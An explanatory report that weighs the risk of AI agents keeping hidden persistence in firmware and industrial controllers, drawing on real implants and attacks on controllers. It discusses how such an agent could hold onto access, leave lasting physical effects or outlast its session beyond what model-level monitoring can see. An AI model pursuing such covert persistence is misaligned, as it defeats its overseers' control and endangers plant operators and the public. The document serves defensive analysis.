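# AI agents and firmware: the risk of hidden persistence in embedded and industrial controllers, and the defenses

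## What would it mean for an AI agent to persist in firmware?

Firmware is the software in a device's permanent memory that runs the device from the moment the power comes on. Keyboards, cameras, routers, servers and water pumps all depend on it. Almost all electronic devices contain some, according to *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018), a notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Owners may update it rarely or never, but many devices will accept new firmware, sometimes over a network, so that the maker can fix faults remotely.

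An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as running commands, editing files and connecting to other machines, as well as to give answers. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, include the ability to "initiate autonomous actions" in their definition. An agent with network access may therefore be able to reach devices whose firmware it could change. The concern is that it might keep a foothold there, or gain control of physical equipment, without the people monitoring the model seeing it. This is plausible because human intruders have hidden code in firmware before. But "persisting in firmware" can mean several different things, and some are much harder to do than others.

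### Small chips and industrial controllers

The smallest of these devices run on a microcontroller, a single chip with a processor, a little memory and connections to sensors or motors. Its flash memory holds the firmware and keeps its contents when the power goes off, but its working memory loses everything. Ngo (2026), in *te-comp*, gives the typical range for two common families of these chips as 512 KB to 4 MB of flash and 128 to 512 KB of working memory, which is less than a single phone photo can take up.

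A programmable logic controller, or PLC, is a rugged industrial computer that reads sensors and commands pumps, valves and motors in a repeating cycle. *SoK*, a 2024 survey of 133 papers on PLC security by López-Morales, Rubio-Medrano and colleagues, traces the PLC to the Modicon 084 of 1968. It replaced panels of electrical relays and let engineers change how a machine behaved without rewiring it. PLCs belong to operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that run physical processes, as opposed to office IT.

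Suppose a PLC has to keep a water tank half full. It reads the level sensor, runs a program that compares the reading with the target to decide whether the pump should be on, and sends the command to the pump. The pump changes the level, the next reading picks up the change, and the cycle repeats. Each pass takes milliseconds, and its length should stay constant. López-Morales and colleagues note that PLCs have a watchdog timer that puts them into a fault state when a pass runs too long. Extra code that slowed the cycle would therefore risk stopping the machine and being noticed.

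Where a process can hurt people, a plant often also has a separate safety controller that shuts the process down when it becomes dangerous. Historically, safety controllers were physically separate from the rest of the control system. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) points out that some modern designs connect the two, so the safety controller can sometimes be reached from the control network.

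### Three things an intruder can change

Someone who gets into a PLC can change its live values, its control logic or its firmware. People often call all three "hacking", but the differences matter a great deal for persistence.

Live values are the numbers that the program is currently working with, such as the tank's target level. MITRE's *Modify Parameter* (2020) gives the example of a value that sets how many seconds a motor should run. The entry is part of ATT&CK, a public catalog of intruders' techniques from MITRE, a US non-profit. Other computers on the network constantly read and write these values during normal operation. A successful write may still achieve nothing. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on four commercial PLCs, notes that the value may not affect the process, or that the control logic may overwrite it.

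Control logic is the program that tells a PLC how to run a particular process. An engineer writes it on an ordinary computer, the engineering station, and loads it onto the controller. In the tank example, an intruder who changes a live value can move the target from half full to full, while one who changes the logic can remove the comparison with the target or add a rule that applies only under certain conditions. MITRE's *Modify Program* (2021) covers changes to the logic.

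The firmware runs beneath the control logic. The PLC's maker supplies it, and it operates the hardware and runs whatever program the engineer has loaded. Engineers can upgrade it from a memory card or over the network, depending on the model. Control of the firmware is more useful to an intruder than control of the logic, because an engineer who inspects the PLC sees only what the firmware passes on. MITRE's *Modify Firmware* (2026) lists rootkit functions, meaning code that hides its own presence, among the uses of malicious firmware. Modifying firmware is difficult, however, because it is specific to the device and usually closed, and a mistake can brick the device, leaving it unable to start.

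### What survives a restart

Firmware changes generally survive a restart, control logic changes usually do, and changes to live values usually do not. All three cases have exceptions, and manufacturers' manuals describe some of them.

Firmware survives a loss of power because it is stored in permanent memory. A change made only to the running copy, in working memory, is lost when the power goes off. For control logic, *Creating a boot application*, a help page from the German drive and controller maker SEW-EURODRIVE, says the engineer also has to save the program as a "boot application". If someone changes the program and skips that step, the controller goes back to the previous program after the next restart.

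Some live values also survive a restart. On the controller that Schneider Electric's *Remanent Variables* describes, ordinary variables return to their starting values after a power cut, but those that the programmer has marked "retain" keep their current values. Variables in a stronger class keep theirs even when an engineer loads a new program from the engineering software. The first 1,000 words of one memory area belong to that class automatically, unless the programmer has assigned them to a variable. An intruder's change to a setting can therefore survive a restart even if there is no unauthorized code on the device.

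Operators also rarely restart industrial controllers. Rebooting a component, the standard remedy in an office, is usually not acceptable in OT, because many processes run continuously and outages have to be planned days or weeks ahead. NIST puts the typical service life of the equipment at 10 to 15 years and sometimes longer. A change that would vanish at the next restart may therefore stay for months, which makes the restart test somewhat weaker for industrial controllers than for laptops.

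### Persistence as security practice defines it

For defenders, persistence is about access. MITRE's *Persistence* defines it as keeping a foothold "across restarts, changed credentials, and other interruptions" that could cut it off. MITRE's version for industrial systems includes changed firmware, changed control logic, infected project files, and the use of default or stolen passwords, which requires no code. MITRE lists changes to live values separately, under *Impair Process Control*, which covers ways to disturb a process. That division mostly fits how PLCs behave, though Schneider Electric's retained variables show that a disturbance can also outlast a restart.

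A change persists if it survives a restart, a reinstallation or a clean-up. An implant is unauthorized code that persists, whether to keep access or to change what the device does.

Two ATT&CK entries cover implants below the operating system of an ordinary computer. The first covers system firmware (the BIOS or its successor, UEFI), which starts the machine and sits between the hardware and the operating system. MITRE's *Pre-OS Boot* (2019) describes malicious updates to this firmware as a means of persistence "that may be difficult to detect". The second entry, also in *Pre-OS Boot* (2019), covers the firmware of components such as hard drives. Code there runs outside both the operating system and the system firmware, and the components may not check their own integrity as well as the system firmware does. Another such component is the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer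 inside servers that lets administrators manage them even when they are off.

Reinstalling the operating system does not remove such code, because the installer normally replaces only the data on the disk, and system firmware is stored on a separate memory chip on the motherboard. When the computer restarts, the altered firmware runs first and then starts the clean operating system. A hard drive or a BMC also keeps its firmware in its own memory and runs it on its own processor. Antivirus software doesn't help much either, because it runs inside the operating system and can examine these parts mainly through the data that their firmware returns.

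PLCs have a similar problem. An engineer who suspects tampering can reload the control logic from the engineering station, but this leaves the firmware unchanged. If the intruder has also infected the project file on that station, reloading puts the unwanted logic back. Cleaning a device always requires writing a trustworthy copy to the right layer.

Owners can check firmware with secure boot and remote attestation. Secure boot checks at every start that the device runs only firmware signed by its maker or owner. Remote attestation lets a device prove to another computer what software it is running. Both depend on a root of trust, a small piece of hardware or unchangeable code that all later checks rely on.

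### What people watching the model can see

Developers and companies that run AI agents rely heavily on model-level monitoring, which tracks an AI system's outputs, reasoning, tool calls and internal activity. How an agent works determines what they can monitor. In the setup that Zhou and colleagues describe, the model receives a task and the history so far and selects one action. A program they call the runner checks the action, carries it out and returns the result. This cycle repeats, leaving a record each time, until the model submits its work or reaches a limit.

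Command logs are valuable because an agent must issue a command to load new firmware onto a device, and the log records it. A monitor that recognizes the command in time can, in principle, stop the attempt. Recognizing it may be hard, since firmware updates are also routine maintenance and the log may show only that a file went from one machine to another.

A controller can accept a new value, and the agent can read it back to confirm it, without anyone learning what happened to the pump. The physical response may also come after the tool call has returned. The monitor cannot rely on the agent's own account either. Zhou and colleagues expected that agents' claims about the controller might be unreliable, so they scored each run using network traffic and an independent record of the simulated process, both collected outside the agent's view. This implies that an operator cannot treat a model's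 log as a record of what the plant did.

Model-level monitoring becomes even less useful once the agent's session ends, because there are no more outputs, reasoning or internal activity to examine. If altered firmware does something a month later, the operator may already have switched off or replaced the model, so evidence has to come from the device and its network. MITRE suggests looking for a device that enters update mode, receives a large transfer from a computer not on the approved list, restarts, and then reports a firmware fingerprint that does not match the owner's inventory. Defenders can look for these signs without knowing whether a person or an AI agent was responsible.

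Another limit is that model-level monitoring works only where someone operates it. A criminal who runs a downloaded model on private hardware has no reason to install a monitor, and monitoring other people's models does not protect the owner of the targeted device.

### The model, its access and its effects

One thing that might persist is the model itself, meaning a copy of its weights (the billions of numbers that make up a trained model) together with the software and computing power to run them. Such a copy could keep acting after its developer had shut down the original. People tend to picture this when they hear the phrase "an AI hiding in firmware."

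Persistence of access is more modest. The model stays in a data center, and the device holds only a foothold, such as a small implant or a password that still works. The intruders behind known firmware implants wanted this kind of access because they could come back and use it later. An agent's session ends, however, and a later session can use the foothold only if somebody runs the agent again and the new session has some record that the foothold exists. Otherwise the foothold is of no use to the agent, though it is still a security hole that other intruders may find.

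An effect can persist even when neither the model nor the access does. For example, a retained variable may hold a wrong value, or control logic may contain an extra rule. Bricking is also a persistent effect, which lasts because the device no longer works. Effects are the easiest of the three to leave behind, and on a controller they can be the most serious, because they can amount to physical leverage, the ability to cause, prevent or threaten a physical effect. Cutting off the agent's network connection would not end a lasting effect, because it doesn't depend on further contact with the agent.

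### How much of a model fits on a chip

Persistence of the model itself is a question of memory before it is a question of skill. The space that a model's weights need is

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

Developers often compress a model's weights to 4 bits each to save space. At that size, a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 50 GB, which is 25,000 times the capacity of a microcontroller with 2 MB of flash. A model with 1 billion parameters needs about 500 MB, or 250 times that capacity. The 2 MB of flash could hold 4 million parameters, but only if it stored nothing else, including the firmware the device needs to work.

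Real formats take slightly more space because they also store scaling factors. The format Ngo used needs 4.5 bits per parameter, so the 100-billion-parameter model would take up about 56 GB.

Ngo's experiment gives a good indication of what a small chip can do at present. It put a language model of 8.3 million parameters, trained to write simple children's stories, on a microcontroller with 4 MB of flash and 512 KB of working memory. The firmware took up 3.62 MB of the flash, and to make it fit, Ngo had to cut the model's vocabulary from 50,257 word pieces to 14,632. The chip then produced about one word piece per second. *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* (2026) reports a failed attempt to fit a model file of about 2.7 MB on a chip with about 2.1 MB of usable flash. Trimming the other code could not have helped, because the model file alone was too large.

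Speed would be an obstacle even with unlimited memory. In standard designs, the computation needed for each word piece is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. At the pace of Ngo's chip, a model with 1 billion parameters would need about two minutes per word piece, and one with 100 billion would need more than three hours. An agent typically writes thousands of word pieces to finish a task.

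This arithmetic rules out a capable model on a small chip by orders of magnitude, but not on every device that people call embedded. Phones already store models with several billion parameters in flash, although their working memory is too small to hold such models comfortably. *Lever* (2026), a study of language models on smartphones, gives a typical flash read speed of 5 GB per second. At that speed, reading the whole model once for every word piece would take ten seconds each time for a 50 GB model, which is nearly useless, and a tenth of a second for a 500 MB model, which is quite practical.

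Industrial controllers also run on a wide range of hardware. López-Morales and colleagues describe software PLCs, which are programs that do a PLC's work on general-purpose machines ranging from microcontrollers to cloud servers. A software PLC on a server can use the server's memory. Some modern PLCs already run AI models, though CISA and ASD's ACSC describe these as lightweight predictive models for jobs such as spotting anomalies, and place language models mostly in the business networks above the plant. Whether a model fits therefore depends on the device, and someone has to check each one. A model that fits may still not be capable enough to act as an agent.

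The argument also doesn't apply to access or effects. An agent could leave a way back in or a wrong set point on a device without storing any of the model's weights there.

### Five conditions

For firmware or a controller to give an AI agent a hidden hold, five things have to be true together.

1. The agent can reach the device, directly or through another computer that connects to it.
2. It can write to the device. Being able to read values, or to find the device on the network, is not enough. A password, a signature check or a physical key switch can stop an agent here.
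3. The change survives. For an implant this means surviving a restart, a reinstallation or a clean-up. For a physical effect it means at least lasting until the process responds, which rules out a value that the control logic overwrites a moment later.
4. The change goes unseen, both by the people watching the model and by the owner of the device. A gap in model-level monitoring does not meet this condition if an operator notices the odd reading or a routine check finds the wrong firmware.
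5. The agent gains something, such as continued access, computing power or physical leverage. An agent that bricks a router by mistake has caused damage and gained nothing.

A defender can stop this particular risk by blocking any one of these conditions, and an experiment in which an agent meets two or three of them has not demonstrated hidden persistence. In PLCBench, for example, Zhou and colleagues grade their agents in stages, from finding the controller, through reading and writing, to a sustained physical effect. These stages correspond well to the conditions of reaching a device, writing to it and achieving something. But the agents could change only live values, and the rules excluded controller management, so the benchmark does not test whether a change to control logic or firmware would survive or go unseen.

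The five conditions are probably not independent, so multiplying their probabilities could give a misleading estimate of how often all of them hold. If they were independent and each had an even chance of holding, all five would hold about 3% of the time (one in 32). But an owner who leaves a controller open to the internet with a default password probably does not compare firmware fingerprints either, so the first, second and fourth conditions tend to hold or fail together. Firmware changes also link the third and fourth, because the layer that best survives a clean-up is also the hardest to inspect. The true chance of all five holding could be well above the product on a neglected device and well below it on a well-kept one.

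## Have attackers kept hidden code in firmware, and how was it found?

Intruders have hidden code in the firmware of PCs, servers, routers and firewalls, and at least one group had tools to do the same to hard drives. Investigators have published only a few such cases and link most to state-backed groups. The code usually survived the owner's clean-up and stayed unnoticed for months or years. Other evidence, such as a reused server or a wiped disk, mostly exposed the intruders. Other capable groups did not use firmware at all.

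### Hard drives

*Equation Group* (2015), a report by the Russian security company Kaspersky, describes a group of intruders active since at least 2001. Their software included two modules that could replace hard drive firmware. The older module worked on six categories of drive and the newer one on twelve, including models from Seagate, Western Digital, Samsung and Toshiba. Code in the firmware would survive formatting the drive and installing a new operating system, and it could store data in hidden sectors of the disk.

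Kaspersky counted more than 500 victims of the group, but only "a few victims" of the drive module. It concluded that the group saved the module for its most valuable targets or very unusual circumstances. Kaspersky did not say who the group worked for. According to EFF, a digital rights organization, Reuters later quoted an anonymous former employee of the US National Security Agency (NSA) who said the agency had developed the malware.

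Kaspersky discovered Equation's tools by accident. One computer in the Middle East carried malware from so many groups that Kaspersky's analysts nicknamed it "The Magnet of Threats". While studying one of those infections, they noticed a module that matched none of the others. That module led them to the rest of Equation's tools. The drive modules are dated 2010 and 2013. A programmer can fake such dates, but if they are right, the first module existed for more than four years before Kaspersky described it.

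Examining more drives would probably not have helped, because any check goes through the drive's own firmware. Kaspersky considered an infected drive practically undetectable and thought replacing a suspect drive was easier and cheaper than repairing it.

### PC start-up firmware

Before 2018, researchers knew of implants in UEFI firmware from conference demonstrations and leaked documents, but nobody had published a case with a real victim. *LoJax* (2018), by the Slovak security company ESET, describes the first such case, which ESET traced to Sednit, a group also known as APT28 or Fancy Bear. The US Justice Department blames that group for the hack of the Democratic National Committee before the 2016 election. ESET does not link the group to any country.

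The discovery began with LoJack, a legitimate anti-theft program. Many laptops come with a LoJack component in their firmware, so the program survives if a thief reinstalls Windows or swaps the disk. In May 2018, Arbor Networks reported altered copies of LoJack that contacted an intruder's servers instead of the maker's. Some of those servers had already appeared in Sednit operations. ESET suspected that Sednit had also copied LoJack's method of surviving, so it looked for a firmware component. Alongside some of the altered copies, it found tools for reading and rewriting a computer's firmware, and it confirmed that they had worked on at least one machine.

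The altered copies existed by early 2017, and ESET found them mostly at government organizations in the Balkans and in Central and Eastern Europe. On a couple of machines, LoJax was the only Sednit malware present. ESET inferred that Sednit kept it there to get back into the network if it lost its other access.

The implant survived a new operating system and a new hard disk, but ESET found that the tool could write to the firmware chip only if the chip's write protection was misconfigured or the chipset had a known flaw that affected only designs older than a generation Intel introduced in 2008. ESET also thought that Secure Boot could have stopped the added module, which had no proper signature. To remove the implant, an owner has to write a clean firmware image made for that exact motherboard, or replace the board.

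Kaspersky reported a second implant of this type, MosaicRegressor, in October 2020. It found the third, MoonBounce, when a firmware scanner it had built into its security products in 2019 flagged one machine in spring 2021. The earlier implants added components to the firmware, but MoonBounce's developers changed an existing one, and the infection left no traces on the hard drive. Kaspersky attributes MoonBounce, with medium to high confidence, to the Chinese-speaking group APT41 or a close affiliate. It could not establish how the intruders changed the firmware, but assumes they did it remotely.

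BlackLotus is a bootkit, malicious code that takes control while the computer starts. Its developer put its files on an ordinary disk partition instead of the firmware chip. ESET's *BlackLotus UEFI bootkit* (2023) explains that code in this position can do almost everything a firmware implant can, without having to defeat the chip's protections. BlackLotus is less durable than a firmware implant, because formatting the disk and reinstalling the operating system would normally remove it.

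The BlackLotus bootkit was on sale on hacking forums for $5,000 by October 2022, and it ran on fully updated Windows 11 computers with Secure Boot on. Microsoft had fixed the underlying flaw in January 2022, but computers still accepted the old, flawed files because nobody had revoked them. A public demonstration of the flaw had been available since August 2022, and ESET thought the developer had probably just adapted it, without needing to understand it deeply. ESET found six installers but could not tell how they reached victims, and did not attribute them to any group. Matrosov, a bootkit specialist at the firmware security company Binarly, had expected Secure Boot to push attackers into firmware, but wrote after ESET's report that he had been wrong.

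### Server management controllers

*Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* (The Record, 2021) reports on iLOBleed, an implant in iLO, HP's BMC. The Iranian security company Amnpardaz described the implant after investigating several incidents since 2020. It survived when the operating system was reinstalled. When administrators tried to update the BMC's firmware, the implant displayed a fake update and a false new version number, but the imitation was imperfect because HP had changed the look of its screens.

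By the time Amnpardaz discovered the implant, the intruders had set it to wipe the servers' disks at intervals. Amnpardaz called this a blunder, since destroying data makes such an expensive tool much easier to notice. Nobody has publicly identified the attacker. SecurityWeek's *Sophisticated iLOBleed Rootkit Targets HP Servers* reports that the victims were organizations in Iran and that Amnpardaz shared nothing more about them.

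HPE (2022), which now makes these servers, says that it released a fix in 2017 and that the vulnerability affected only the fourth generation of iLO. The fix was available about three years before the first known incidents. It is not certain that the intruders got in this way, because they may have reached the BMC from a server they already controlled.

In June 2025 CISA added the first BMC flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. The flaw was in MegaRAC, AMI's very widely used BMC software, and it let an intruder become an administrator without a password. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* dates the listing to June 25 and gives a deadline of July 16 for fixing the flaw. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* presents the listing as a sign that attackers are moving to such components, but Eclypsium found the flaw and sells BMC security, so it has an interest in that reading.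 CISA gave no details of the attacks, so the listing shows that someone used the flaw but not that anyone left an implant.

In *Lights Out*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Moore (2026) counted 83,659 BMCs that responded over the public internet, excluding 27,796 addresses that were probably decoys. The US government first warned about the design of BMCs' remote access in July 2013, twelve years before CISA's listing.

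### Routers and firewalls

Routers and firewalls account for the largest numbers of infected devices. They face the internet, run for years and rarely carry antivirus software. In May 2018 Talos, Cisco's threat research group, exposed VPNFilter, malware that it estimated had infected at least 500,000 routers and storage devices in at least 54 countries since 2016 or earlier. Restarting a device removed the later stages of the malware, which did the spying, but not the first stage. The FBI seized a web address that the first stage used to fetch the others, and asked owners to restart their routers. US and British agencies attribute VPNFilter to Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence.

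The same agencies describe Cyclops Blink as Sandworm's replacement for it. They exposed Cyclops Blink in February 2022 and said it had been active since at least June 2019. It mainly affected WatchGuard firewalls, and the company estimated that about 1% of its active devices were affected. According to MITRE, Cyclops Blink altered genuine firmware as the device downloaded it, so installing an update would not have removed the implant.

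### The Cisco firewalls, with and without secure boot

A 2025 campaign against Cisco's firewalls comes closest to a natural experiment on secure boot, because only some models have it. Several governments asked Cisco for help that May. The intruders had used previously unknown flaws to enter the company's ASA firewalls, then switched off logging and crashed devices to prevent diagnosis. On some devices, they also altered ROMMON, the firmware that starts the firewall, so that their access survived restarts and software upgrades. Cisco (2025) links the campaign with high confidence to the group behind ArcaneDoor, an espionage campaign it reported in early 2024. It does not name a country or say how many devices were affected, and describes the affected customers only as a "limited set."

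Cisco's list of models looks like strong evidence for secure boot.

| Models | Secure boot | What Cisco had seen by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ASA 5512-X, 5515-X, 5525-X, 5545-X, 5555-X, 5585-X | No | Compromised devices, some with altered start-up firmware |
| ASA 5506-X (three versions), 5508-X, 5516-X | Yes | No compromise |
| All Firepower and Secure Firewall models | Yes | No compromise |

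But this comparison doesn't show that secure boot protected the start-up firmware, because Cisco had seen no successful intrusion of any kind on models with secure boot. Better evidence would be devices that the intruders had entered but whose start-up firmware they had failed to change. The intruders may simply have prepared their attack for the older hardware, which has a different design.

In April 2026, US and British agencies partly filled that gap by publishing an analysis of Firestarter, a backdoor on Firepower and Secure Firewall devices. CISA (2026) announced the analysis along with new orders to federal agencies. So the same group had entered models with secure boot after all. *CISA reports persistent FIRESTARTER backdoor on Cisco ASA device in federal network* (Paganini, 2026) dates the compromise of one federal agency's firewall to September 2025, the month in which Cisco first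 reported that it had no evidence of compromise on such devices. The agencies called the campaign widespread but did not say how many victims there were, according to The Stack's *Firestarter backdoor used for persistence on Cisco boxes in widespread campaign*.

Firestarter sat in the base operating system of these firewalls, above the start-up firmware. Cisco says it survived the September 2025 security updates and every ordinary restart or shutdown command. Unplugging the firewall removed it, but Cisco advises reinstalling the whole system instead, because a sudden loss of power can damage the device.

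The group altered start-up firmware on firewalls without secure boot, but on firewalls with secure boot it used a foothold that a loss of power erased. We would expect this if secure boot protected the lowest layer, but it does not prove it, since neither Cisco nor the agencies report that the group tried and failed to alter the start-up firmware of the newer models. The two product lines also differ in other ways, and the five ASA models with secure boot, the nearest match to the compromised ones, still show no intrusions.

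Even if secure boot did work, the intruders could still keep their implant on a firewall. Cisco had expressed high confidence in 2025 that upgrading would break the attack chain, but Firestarter survived the upgrade on firewalls that already had it. After upgrading, few owners would think to unplug a firewall that was working.

### Why capable intruders often did without firmware persistence

Volt Typhoon, a group that the US government links to the Chinese state, hid its traffic behind hundreds of hijacked home and small-office routers in the United States. Most were Cisco and Netgear models that their makers no longer updated. The malware ran only in working memory, so a restart removed it. The US Justice Department announced in January 2024 that the FBI had deleted it remotely under a court order.

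The group hardly needed persistence to hide traffic. A restarted router still had the flaw that had let the malware in, so the group could infect it again or switch to another that worked just as well. Code that exists only in working memory also leaves investigators less to examine.

Volt Typhoon relied mainly on stolen passwords and on administrative tools already present in the networks it targeted. US agencies reported in February 2024 that the group had kept access to some of these networks for at least five years. It did so without placing code below the operating system, and its access lasted longer than any firmware implant described here is known to have lasted.

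Firmware implants take more effort to develop because much of the work is specific to one device model. Sednit's operators collected details of each machine's hardware before they tried to change its firmware, since the way around the protections differs by platform. Equation's developers had to learn undocumented commands for each manufacturer's drives. An intruder who bricked a device by mistake would alert its owner and lose existing access. Once investigators publish details of an implant, defenders everywhere can search for it.

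Firmware persistence therefore makes most sense for an intruder who expects a thorough clean-up and cannot easily return. An AI agent that wanted to keep access would face the same trade-off. In most networks it could do so far more easily with a working password or a forgotten account, so people who look for persistence only in firmware would miss the more likely places.

### How much skill it takes

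In 2015 Kaspersky judged that almost no advanced group except Equation could rewrite hard drive firmware. Three years later, Sednit used less original methods. Its tools used a component of RWEverything (a free utility for reading a computer's low-level settings), exploited a flaw that was already public, and imitated a commercial product's method of persistence. By late 2022, BlackLotus was on sale to anyone for $5,000.

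This is weaker evidence of falling skill requirements than it seems, because the three did different things. Equation rewrote the firmware of many makers' drives, while BlackLotus did not rewrite any firmware. Controlling the start-up process from the disk became easier, but MoonBounce, a true firmware implant from about the same period as BlackLotus, still took a thorough understanding of how UEFI firmware starts a computer.

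The target's weakness mattered at least as much as the intruder's skill. LoJax depended on badly configured or old PCs, and the ROMMON changes appeared only on older firewalls without secure boot. A fix for the flaw that HPE connects with iLOBleed had been available since 2017. Three of the six compromised ASA models had passed their last date of support by 2023, and the other three reached it in September 2025. Neglected equipment like this is the realistic target for an attacker of modest skill, whether human or AI.

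### What gave the intruders away

| Case | Earliest known trace | Found or published | What led investigators to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equation drive modules | 2010, if the file's date is genuine | February 2015 | Study of other malware on the same computer |
| LoJax | Early 2017 | September 2018 | Altered anti-theft software and reused servers |
| MoonBounce | March 2020 (the attackers' servers) | Spring 2021 | A scanner that inspects PC firmware |
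| iLOBleed | 2020 | December 2021 | Investigation of attacks in which disks were wiped |
| BlackLotus (on disk) | October 2022 | Late 2022 | Reports from ESET's security products |
| Firestarter (in the operating system) | September 2025 | April 2026 | Suspicious network connections |

Only MoonBounce was found by inspecting the firmware. In the other cases, the intruders did something visible outside the hidden layer. To be useful to an intruder, an implant must eventually communicate or act. LoJax and MoonBounce were both built to place or run ordinary malware in Windows, which security products scan, and that malware then contacted servers on the internet. CyberScoop reports that CISA found Firestarter at the federal agency by investigating suspicious connections that its continuous network monitoring had picked up.

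This matters for the fourth condition, that an AI agent's change goes unseen. An implant that stays completely silent may be very hard to find, but it is of no use to whoever planted it until it becomes active. An agent that left one behind would eventually have to contact it, and the device owner's network monitoring could detect that contact even if the log of the agent's original session was long gone. An implant set to cause a delayed physical effect is an exception, because it needs no further communication.

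### The cases nobody has found

These cases are all intrusions that somebody discovered, so they are not a representative sample. An intruder who reuses servers, shares a machine with five other groups or starts wiping disks is much more likely to appear in a public report than one who does none of these. The delays in the table have the same problem, since the table cannot include an implant that is still undiscovered after ten years.

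Very few cases are public. MITRE lists three named examples of malicious system firmware and two of malicious component firmware, and it leaves out MoonBounce. Details of some known cases are also withheld from the public. Kaspersky, for example, described one bootkit attack on government organizations in the Middle East in detail only to paying customers. Before LoJax, leaks had revealed UEFI implants from the surveillance company Hacking Team and from the Vault 7 collection, so working tools existed for years without a publicly reported victim.

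Equation gives a rough idea of how large the undercount can be. Kaspersky counted about 500 victims, but because the malware could delete itself, the company assumed there had probably been tens of thousands. If so, investigators saw a few percent of them at most. The malware was also mainly ordinary Windows malware, which is much easier to find than altered firmware.

How far to correct for this depends on the device. PCs have been searched on a large scale. Kaspersky's scanner had been running on its customers' computers for about two years when it found MoonBounce, on one machine. If firmware implants were common on ordinary PCs, that search should have found more, unless most of them can evade the scanner. They are therefore probably rare on PCs and reserved for selected targets.

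The same lack of reports means much less for BMCs, hard drives and network equipment. Very few security products can look inside a BMC, and checks on a hard drive rely on what the drive reports about itself. A finding of "no evidence" of compromise on Cisco's newer firewalls proved wrong within seven months. Such devices could plausibly hold many times more undiscovered implants than known ones, but nobody has the data to estimate how many.

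## What physical damage have attacks on industrial controllers done?

Attacks on industrial controllers have destroyed uranium centrifuges, cut power to about 225,000 customers, forced a petrochemical plant into emergency shutdowns and stopped water pumps in American towns. No public report links a death to any of the incidents described here, and most of the disruption lasted hours or days. People planned and directed all of these attacks, and usually did the damage through live values, settings or control logic. When they changed firmware, they mostly did so to break the device, and they used it to keep hidden control only once, at a Saudi plant in 2017.

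### Stuxnet

Stuxnet sabotaged Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz by changing the control logic in the plant's Siemens PLCs. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built the malware. The controllers had no internet connection, so Stuxnet spread through USB drives and infected computers until it reached a Windows machine that engineers used to program them. From there it inserted its own code into the controllers' programs. When an engineer read a program back, the infected machine left out the inserted code.

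Stuxnet left the PLCs' Siemens firmware unchanged. It hid its code on them only from the infected engineering station, so an engineer who connected a clean computer would have seen it. Langner, a German control systems specialist, found that one version also hid the physical effects of the attack. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop during the attack, so the operators' screens showed nothing unusual.

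Analysts at the security company Symantec worked out the timing of another version's attack from its code. That version ran the centrifuges too fast for 15 minutes, left them alone for 27 days, and then slowed them almost to a stop for 50 minutes. Damage spread out like this looks much like the result of poor manufacturing.

The Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group, estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. The estimate relies on counts by international inspectors, and this type of centrifuge often broke on its own, so the number Stuxnet broke is uncertain. Iran had spare machines and continued enriching uranium. Stuxnet became public in June 2010, after a Belarusian antivirus company investigated computers in Iran that kept restarting.

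### The Ukrainian blackout of 2015

On December 23, 2015, intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors. They had entered the companies' office networks months earlier through infected email attachments and stolen the passwords that staff used to reach the control systems remotely. They then used the operators' control software to open circuit breakers at dozens of substations. They didn't need to reprogram any controllers to do this, because opening a breaker takes only a live command.

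The intruders then overwrote the firmware of communication gateways, the converters that pass commands from the control center to older substation equipment. Wired reported that they did this at 16 substations. The gateways stopped working, so operators could no longer close the breakers there from the control room. The breaker commands caused the blackout, and the ruined firmware made it harder to end. The intruders also wiped computers and flooded a telephone line that customers used to report outages.

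Power came back within about six hours because crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. But more than two months later, workers still had to operate some breakers manually because the gateways were beyond repair. Ukraine's distributors had staff and switches for manual operation, which limited the harm. A more automated grid might have taken longer to recover.

### Triton and the key switch

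In 2017, intruders used malware called Triton against safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The US government blames a Russian state research institute. A safety controller acts only when something else goes wrong, so disabling one may have no visible effect until then.

The plant's safety controllers, made by Schneider Electric, had a physical key switch that blocks changes to the program in the "run" position and allows them in the "program" position. The plant had left the switch in "program", so the intruders, who already controlled a computer on the safety network, could load their own code without touching the key.

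Triton first added a small program to the controller's logic. That program altered the running copy of the firmware in working memory. The altered firmware would then carry out the intruders' instructions in any key position, so turning the key back to "run" would not have locked them out. This was the most advanced firmware-level attack described here, but it probably would not have survived a restart, because the change was only in working memory.

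It did not stay hidden for long either. These controllers have three processors that check each other's results. In August 2017 one of these checks failed, and the controllers safely shut the process down, as designed. Staff had blamed a similar shutdown in June on an equipment fault. US agencies later said the plant stopped for several days. The security company Mandiant, which investigated, believed the intruders caused the shutdown by accident while still working on a way to do physical damage.

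### Viasat's modems

On February 24, 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems belonging to customers of the US company Viasat. They entered through a misconfigured remote-access gateway and used Viasat's management system to send commands that overwrote data in the modems' permanent memory, so the modems could no longer connect. The United States, the EU and Britain blamed Russia.

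Industrial equipment can also depend on devices that are not controllers, such as modems. In Germany, the wind turbine maker Enercon lost remote monitoring and control of 5,800 turbines. The turbines kept generating power because their local controllers did not need the satellite link. Viasat said a factory reset could restore the modems, but it shipped nearly 30,000 replacements in about a month because that was often quicker.

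### Unitronics and the Lviv heating controllers

Two attacks in the following years needed much less preparation. In November 2023, a group that the US government links to Iran's Revolutionary Guards began attacking PLCs made by the Israeli company Unitronics. Many of these PLCs were open to the internet and still had their default password or no password. The attackers put an anti-Israel message on the controllers' screens and replaced the control logic. The US government later counted at least 75 compromised devices, including at least 34 in American water systems.

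In Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, one of the PLCs ran a station that maintains water pressure in two townships. An alarm alerted the staff, who switched to manual operation, and customers kept their water. In the west of Ireland, an attack on a small water scheme left about 180 homes without water for two days. The attackers had chosen the equipment because of its maker's nationality and probably knew little about what each PLC controlled.

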